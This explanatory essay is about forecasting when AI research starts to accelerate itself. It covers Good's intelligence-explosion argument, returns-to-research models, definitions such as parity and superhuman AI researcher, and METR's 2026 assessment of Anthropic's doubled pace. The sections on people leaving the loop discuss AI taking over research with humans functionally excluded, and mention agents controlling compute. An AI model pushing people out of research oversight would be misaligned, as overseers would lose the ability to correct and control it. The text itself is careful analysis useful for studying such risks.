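# Forecasting When AI Research Begins to Accelerate Itself: How to State, Elicit and Compare the Probabilities

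## The feedback loop and what a forecast of it says

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. This creates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research further. The loop is commonly called recursive self-improvement (RSI), although some authors reserve that term for a stage at which the loop no longer needs humans. Forecasters have given very different probabilities that the loop will become self-accelerating by a particular year. To interpret those probabilities, readers need some understanding of how the loop works and what a forecaster claims by giving a probability for a particular date.

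### From Good's argument to the laboratories

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He left implicit that each better machine would design a better one still.

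"Unquestionably" is too strong. The premises imply a chain of machines, each better than the one that designed it, but they don't specify how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in this chain improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

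Good also placed the start of the process after machines overtake people. AI entered AI research well before that, and piecemeal. One turn of the loop inside a laboratory now goes roughly as follows. A researcher picks a question, such as whether a change to the training data makes a model better at mathematics. AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, running code as they go) write the code, launch the experiment and fix what crashes. The researcher decides which results to believe. Improvements that hold up go into the next large training run, which produces a model that can take on longer and vaguer tasks than its predecessor.

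The laboratories have published some figures on how much of this work AI does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a broader Anthropic figure, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in mid-August.

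All of these measure activity, which is a poor guide to progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. People still choose the goals at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In OpenAI's data, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

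### Why a loop need not run away

A feedback loop only requires that some of the output comes back as input. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for loops that explode, loops that raise the speed of progress by some multiple and leave it there, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Several things could keep a loop from exploding.

Ideas get harder to find because the easy discoveries come first. In fields from computer hardware to drug development, a constant rate of progress has therefore required more and more researchers. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work.

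Tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit the speedup. If AI made nine tenths of a project instantaneous but a person still had to do the last tenth, the project would go ten times faster, and further improvements to the automated part would not speed it up any more. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. The limit would disappear if AI learned those tasks too, but Chan and colleagues have no data on which tasks will remain unautomated or how much they will limit the speedup.

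Research also needs computing power ("compute") for experiments, and the supply of chips does not grow just because researchers work faster. A July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, includes a guess that Anthropic's research as a whole would double in speed only when its researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. Labour uplift (how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it) is therefore different from the pace of progress (how fast AI capabilities improve, as a multiple of some earlier rate). Much confusion comes from quoting labour uplift as if it were the pace of progress.

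Some steps in the loop take time, such as a frontier training run, which can last three months or more. Ord calls the time for one full trip round the loop the "generation time" and shows that capability can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.

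It is harder to say what counts as a bigger research workforce. The simplest models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that some number of first-year computer-science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, making AI cheaper to run strengthens the feedback loop less than a headcount suggests. Chan and colleagues note that a gain in capability would then add more to the workforce than the simple models allow.

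*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, points out that demonstrated gains over a limited number of generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

### The returns parameter r

Tom Davidson and his co-authors use one number, r, to weigh the growth of the AI workforce against the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines r as the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" covers every source of progress except additional compute, and it doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

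If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software doubles the workforce. If r is 1, the next doubling of software needs cumulative effort to double, which takes twice as much work as the previous doubling. The doubled workforce does this in the same time, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is 2, cumulative effort has to grow only 1.41-fold, and the larger workforce takes less time than before. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple, and the larger workforce takes twice as long as before.

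In Davidson and Houlden's formula, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much additional labour helps. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that p is 1, meaning that researchers never get in one another's way or wait for chips.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 180 months |
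| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 31 months |

If r is 0.5, AI keeps improving AI forever, but progress still slows. If r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes progress would actually become infinite; the formula must stop holding before then. Davidson and Houlden account for this by subtracting a little from r at every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling on how good software can get, so even an explosion eventually slows down.

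Nobody knows the true value of r. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which has comparatively good data. They raise it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes more capable models possible, and to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as the field matures. Each step involves considerable judgement, and their final range, 0.4 to 3.6, extends well below and above 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. In two of these, the 90% interval extends below 1. The data also come from years in which compute was growing quickly, which probably makes the estimates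 of r too high.

An r above 1 fixes the direction of change and leaves its speed open. In a worked example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives an r of about 1.4 and a p of 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after nine doublings, or roughly 17 months. A p above 1 is a surprising value, since it means that twice as many researchers get more than twice as much done. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply a p of 0.3. Put that into the same calculation, with the same r and the same starting speed, and each doubling takes 94% as long as the last. The tenfold acceleration then needs about forty doublings and six years. (Davidson and Houlden get their fast start elsewhere: on their median guess, full automation multiplies the speed of software progress by eight before r comes into play.)

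Ord also uses the symbol r, but for an exponent in a growth equation. In general, his r and Davidson's match only in whether they are above or below 1. Davidson's r describes what happens once AI does all the research, so a forecast for a particular year also needs assumptions about how soon that will happen.

### Credences, curves, medians and modes

A probability that the loop takes off by some year is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 should think 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A credence is specific to one person at one time and is based on the evidence that person had then.

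Good made an early forecast of the intelligence explosion. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century and would set off an explosion. That is a credence above 0.5 with a deadline at the end of 2000, and no such machine had been built by then. Someone who gives such events a probability a little over one half expects to be wrong nearly half the time, so this one failure is weak evidence against Good's judgement. It would be much stronger evidence if he had said 95%.

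Good named one deadline. A fuller forecast gives a probability for every deadline, which forms a cumulative probability curve. Here is part of such a curve, with invented numbers.

| By the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it has happened | 2% | 12% | 30% | 42% | 50% | 55% |
| Added during the year | 2 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Such a curve never falls, because anything that has happened by the end of 2028 has also happened by the end of 2030. It may also stop short of 100%. This forecaster's curve might reach 75% in 2040, with the other 25% covering later dates and the possibility that the event never happens.

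The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, here the end of 2030. The mode is the most likely year, where the curve rises most, here 2028. They differ because the curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens over decades. A reader can easily take "most likely in 2028" to mean "probably by 2028", but this forecaster gives that only a 30% chance. Someone who gives the event less than a 50% chance of ever happening can still have a mode, but has no median.

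### Who makes the forecasts

Staff at the AI laboratories see evidence that others do not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Staff also have a stake in the answer, and their employers publish goals that outsiders easily mistake for forecasts, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

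Independent modellers, such as Davidson at the research organisation Forethought or the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, work from equations and trends that anyone can inspect. Academic researchers mostly answer surveys or comment without giving a number. When Scientific American asked the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa about Anthropic's evidence, he answered, "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." Superforecasters have been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, but often know little about AI. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a probability and publish a combined figure. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 15 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 15%.

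The groups overlap. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Davidson himself. The groups also do not divide neatly into optimists and sceptics about the loop. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards high degrees of automation, and the other expected a slower rise that levels off much earlier. The camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve their disagreement.

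Published probabilities that the loop takes off before roughly 2029 run from under 10% to over 60%, even though the forecasters have read much the same evidence. One forecaster may define takeoff as a doubled pace of progress, and another as a laboratory that runs without human researchers. Deadlines that sound alike can differ by a year, some of the probabilities are conditional on another event happening first, and a forecast from early 2025 may be listed with one from November 2026. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the forecasters all answered the same question on the same day.

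## Which event the forecast is about

A forecaster who gives a probability that "the loop begins" usually has one of four events in mind: AI becomes able to do the research by itself, progress speeds up by some multiple, each round of progress starts to bring the next one sooner, or people stop taking part in the process. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will expect all four within a year or two of one another, and may see no need to say which one the probability is for. But the events can also come many years apart, and some can happen without the others ever following.

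### What AI could do without people

The lowest threshold is "adequacy", one of three that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, defines on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She considers how much of a field's output would disappear if every human were removed from it. In farming the loss has always been 100%, because tractors do nothing without people. AI research reaches adequacy when the loss first falls below 100%, so that AI alone would make some progress, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed progress up. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only adds overhead for a computer.

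In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt applies the idea of parity to the leading AI company. By his definition, the company reaches AI R&D parity when it would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. Those fired would include all staff who can program or have done machine-learning research.

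A company can pass parity before AI can replace its researchers. Suppose researchers and AI together produce 10 units of progress a month, AI alone would produce 4, and the researchers with 2020-era AI would produce 1. The company has passed parity, because 4 is more than 1, but it would lose 60% of its progress if it fired all its researchers. Definitions of "full automation" set a much lower limit on that loss. Cotra's limit is 25%, which she calls pretty arbitrary, and Greenblatt's is about 5%.

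The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones of this kind. The first, an automated coder, covers only programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) sets this milestone at the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), must also have research taste, the group's term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Under the rough description in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company would rather have a SAR and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI.

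That is harder to reach than Greenblatt's parity, because the AI has to beat the world's best researchers, not just the company's own. People can still contribute after the AI reaches it. In the example above, if the world's best team would produce 3 units a month, AI that produces 4 on its own counts as a SAR, but the company would still lose 60% of its progress by firing its staff.

The definition of a SAR used to be much more demanding. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required AI that could do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers, on 5% of the company's compute. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, dropped those multiples and required only the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers. SAR forecasts from April 2025 and November 2026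 are therefore about different events, even though the name and the forecasters are the same.

In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He doesn't specify how good the successor must be or how long it may take to build, and he thinks even fairly uncreative AI could advance itself, though more slowly. Taken literally, his definition is closer to Cotra's adequacy than to parity, but the rest of the essay describes research automated from end to end, which suggests he means something stronger. The type of successor also matters, because he expects a demonstration with a non-frontier model within a year or two but says frontier models may be harder, since they cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard.

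The loosest definition in use is probably the one Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the 25 researchers they interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. It covered any AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They adapted it from a definition that required AI to be able to substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company, and loosened it to avoid leading the participants. The agents that wrote most of Anthropic's code in 2026 meet the loose definition but fall well short of the strict one.

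### How fast progress goes

Some thresholds are defined by the pace of progress, regardless of who does the work. The most detailed one is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more dangerous. One of the policy's thresholds concerns automated research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress.

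Dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic measures this against the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and against the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, and not just from more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, so that a continuing trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

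The word "expect" would let Anthropic declare the threshold met before any doubling had happened. "Plausible" is a weak standard for attributing the doubling to AI. But the final clause makes the threshold harder to meet, because a rate that doubled and then stayed at the new level would not clearly qualify.

Anthropic uses "double the rate" to mean "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years". In its example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two years' gains, which multiply to 81-fold (9 × 9), though a reader could easily have guessed 18-fold. Anthropic spelled out the definition in April 2026 after readers noted that the wording could be clearer.

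Forecasters in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, considered a threefold pace, which would fit three ordinary years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, three ordinary years of progress amount to a 729-fold gain.

Google DeepMind has separate critical levels for the automation and the acceleration of machine-learning research, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. As of October 2026, DeepMind listed its Gemini 4 Argon model as having reached neither level.

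### Whether each round brings the next one sooner

The third event is self-sustaining acceleration, in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before. It is closest to Good's explosion. Once AI does all the research, this happens when r is above 1, meaning that the feedback overcomes diminishing returns, as Forethought puts it.

A forecaster still has to say what else may change. If a company buys chips faster and faster, its doublings can get shorter without any feedback from AI. A strict version of the condition therefore holds the supply of chips fixed. No real company will do that, so the forecast would be about what would have happened with fixed chips, which someone has to estimate from a model.

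The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project includes an even stricter test, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity". After full automation, it holds compute and coding ability fixed and lets only research taste improve. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the model does not pass this test, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. With compute growing as usual, the same model gives a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) in under three years. Very fast progress does not require passing the strict test, so a forecaster can consistently give the strict event a low probability and superintelligence soon a higher one.

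### Whether people still take part

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several events that people give timelines for. One is AI taking over AI research, leaving humans "functionally out of the loop". Unlike a SAR, which concerns what a company's AI could do, this event concerns how the company works.

The handover could come well after AI is capable of doing the research. A company might keep people in charge because it doesn't trust its models, because a regulator insists, or because its safety policy requires someone to review each training run. In principle the handover could also come earlier, although Cotra thinks nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that was barely adequate. One professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expects companies to remove humans "by all means" once humans become the bottleneck.

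"Functionally" is needed because a person can keep a formal role without doing anything that matters. A research director who approves 300 proposals a day and has never rejected one has only a formal role. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes records that would help to tell the difference, such as how researchers divide their time, how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and what their AI systems have permission to do. It separates these from measures of the pace of progress, since people could lose control of research whether or not it had sped up.

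Some definitions combine several events. Field and colleagues told their participants that in an intelligence explosion each generation of AI arrives "faster and better than the last time", and that past a certain point the process no longer needs human intervention. A participant who expected progress to keep accelerating under human direction would have had no clear way to answer.

### Cases in which the events come apart

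Suppose a company replaces all its researchers with AI, its stock of chips stays fixed, and r is 0.5. Davidson and Houlden treat the initial speed-up from automation as separate from r and give it a range of twofold to 32-fold, with the median of eight mentioned earlier. At that median, if software had been doubling every 12 months, the first doubling after automation would take a month and a half. With an r of 0.5 (and a p of 1), each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the next four take 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. After ten and a half months, progress is back at its old pace, and it keeps slowing. Someone who had forecast a self-sustaining loop would be wrong, even though the company fully automated its research and its software progressed at two to eight times the old pace for most of a year.

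In the opposite case, progress is fast but people are still in charge. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in 2025 that a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still need time to discuss the results and choose what to try next. Elite human scientists would direct large teams of AI agents. If that guess is applied to Anthropic's example, with compute growing threefold a year as before, algorithmic efficiency grows 243-fold (3⁵) in a year. Combined with the growth in compute, that makes 729-fold growth, so the overall pace triples while people still choose the experiments.

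AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated, which matters for how a company judges its own risk. METR (2026) reviewed the research-and-development part of Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company had overlooked this possibility in its argument.

Finally, suppose that a new AI tool doubles the overall pace of progress on the day it arrives and then never improves. This would meet a rate threshold, at least at first, but the gain would not compound. Nor would the doubled pace last, because the company would use up the easy ideas twice as fast while its workforce grew no faster than before. The AI Futures Project's first *AI 2027* timelines model implicitly and wrongly assumed that a permanent twofold uplift would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. Correcting that error and lowering the estimates of uplift from early AI made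 the model's median date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

| Case | AI could replace the researchers | Pace at least doubles | Each doubling comes sooner | People out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation with r at 0.5 | Yes | For about ten months | No | Yes |
| Superhuman coder directed by people | No | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| A tool that never improves | No | At first | No | No |

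### Is there a moment at which it begins?

Some people reject the question of when recursive self-improvement starts. Mowshowitz credits the journalist Kelsey Piper with the point that it has no single starting time. The history so far supports her. AI took over much of the coding at the leading laboratories while people kept choosing the experiments, and nobody could name the day it began helping to build its successor. Field and colleagues describe a gradual progression from tools that speed up researchers, to AI that handles parts of a project, to AI that runs whole research cycles. Cotra wrote that she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, since no company would have run the test.

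Mowshowitz accepts the point but still finds a threshold useful. His threshold is a time when the loop has clearly begun in earnest, people are increasingly out of it, and progress is accelerating in a way we should expect to continue through advances that would once have taken many years. This seems right to me for planning.

Anthropic's policy needs a measurable threshold for when AI research has begun to accelerate itself, so that the company knows when to tighten its security. Such a threshold can be set even if the change is gradual and has no exact starting date.

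The choice of threshold changes the forecast. Cotra warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple the time to their median date by changing the definition. Her own guesses were a couple of years to adequacy and another couple to parity. Greenblatt's forecasts are much less sensitive to the definition. In spring 2026 he gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%, although full automation sounds like a far higher bar.

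This is probably because AI would pass high thresholds in quick succession if progress were fast by the time it reached them. Cotra expects only a year between parity and supremacy. If parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt's median estimate is that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything about 1.75 years later. But his median dates for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, because both distributions have long tails of late dates, which push the later median out further. Someone who expects the last tasks to take decades to automate might put parity in 2032 and supremacy in 2070, so their answer would depend mostly on which event the question is about.

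### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

Rate thresholds are also ambiguous, because "twice as fast" can refer to several stages of the research process. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's then-recent report that the overall pace at Anthropic had doubled, and infers how much faster the researchers themselves must be working.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. She assumes that AI speeds up only the algorithms, while training compute grows as before. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. Training compute grows by its usual factor of 3, so algorithms must improve by a factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. If algorithms normally account for a share s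 of growth (counted in doublings), their progress must speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/s to double the overall pace. A share of one half gives 3, and a share of two thirds gives 2.5. She estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double their discoveries. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

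rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½

If experiment compute stays on its previous path, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

That is the uplift needed at the start. A doubled pace uses up the easy discoveries faster, and since the human workforce grows at about its old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at the doubled pace, the uplift at Anthropic must be around 10x, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

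A tenfold uplift is a bigger change than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Ten people cannot do one person's ten days of work in a single day, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, coding speed grows roughly with the square root of the number of coders, so a tenfold speed-up would take about a hundred times as many coders. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research tenfold.

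The weakest assumption is that labour and compute have equal weight. If labour had a weight of two thirds, tripling algorithmic progress would take 5.2 times as much labour, and with a weight of one third it would take 27 times as much. The July note for METR includes a guess that research doubles in speed when researchers work 3.5 times as fast. As a rough check, that corresponds to a labour weight of about 0.55, close to Cotra's 0.5.

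Cobb-Douglas also assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula in which σ measures how well one can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. With equal weights on labour and compute and a σ of 2, the tripling of algorithmic progress in Anthropic's example would take about six times the labour. With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double progress.

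Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute, so abundant labour would not bring enormous speed-ups. This suggests that σ is below 1, but the interviews cannot be used to estimate how far below. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 is best treated as the result of one simple formula, and the true figure is higher if labour is a poor substitute for compute.

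The same formulas can also be used to calculate output from inputs. METR's July note applies Cobb-Douglas to a researcher's own output. The inputs are code and everything else, and code is weighted by the share of time spent coding. If coding takes half the time and nothing else speeds up, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research output. The table below combines this with Cotra's assumptions and Anthropic's example, and leaves out the later effect of ideas getting harder to find.

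| What is "2x" | Labour uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| Speed of researchers | 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| Algorithmic progress | 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| Overall capabilities | 9x | 3x | 2x |

An engineer who says "AI makes us twice as fast" could mean any row of the table. On these assumptions, progress is 10% faster in the first row, and the last row meets the numerical part of Anthropic's threshold.

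Published forecasts use most of these meanings. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a twofold speed-up refers to research engineering, which is near the top of the table. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the speed-up of software engineers to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "AI R&D progress multiplier" covers only algorithmic progress, so their fivefold figure for a superhuman coder belongs in the third column.

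Two other usages don't fit the table. Lifland and colleagues count only the part of the speed-up that AI causes, so they convert METR's doubled pace at Anthropic to about 1.7x. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures a "pace of progress" in which 1x means keeping up with the *AI 2027* scenario. It puts the actual pace at roughly 65% of that, but this figure can't be used to tell whether progress was faster or slower than in earlier years.

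## Whether the loop had already begun in autumn 2026

Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best-documented case for testing these definitions. METR published an assessment of the company on 5 November, after its staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

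### METR's estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that, for well-specified tasks, the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had probably doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task is one that can be stated clearly and whose result can be graded. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could publish is a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI designed the ECI to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025. METR could include models that were never released, because it knew when most Anthropic employees had started using them.

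| METR's analysis of the index | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% interval around it | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Changing that assumption gives results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore the better guide to what the index can show by itself.

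METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4x figure. Its figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would make 1.9x an overestimate of the speed-up. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4x figure too low.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 if the doubling is divided up by multiplication (2^0.8), or by 1.8 if it is divided up by addition (1 + 0.8). Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more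 ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

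So the published conclusion depends partly on how far one trusts METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also counts in METR's favour that the team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

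### Anthropic's own position

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete evaluations had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements.

METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic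 risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic said in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already met it.

These positions are close. Since the policy also counts an expected doubling, a company confident of observing one soon would already meet the threshold. The main argument for "not yet" is that the threshold concerns overall capabilities, while the published measurement covers well-specified tasks. A true figure of 1.8 or 1.9 would also fall short of a doubling, though no one can currently measure the pace that precisely.

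### Google DeepMind found no speed-up

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

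The following month, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. Two days earlier, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) had reported him as saying that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. Agents at DeepMind already control an undisclosed share of the compute, and they choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model.

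Kavukcuoglu uses the term in different senses in his two remarks. In the first, it covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can matter a great deal without speeding up research, because a laboratory may need the extra effort just to keep a steady pace as ideas get harder to find. DeepMind may also have sped up since October.

DeepMind's report is good evidence against a doubling of the pace across the industry. It is weaker evidence against a doubling at Anthropic, because each company compared its own index with its own past, and the two may use their agents differently. Still, if coding agents were enough to double the pace, we would expect some sign of it at DeepMind, where AI also writes most of the code.

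### What public models could do

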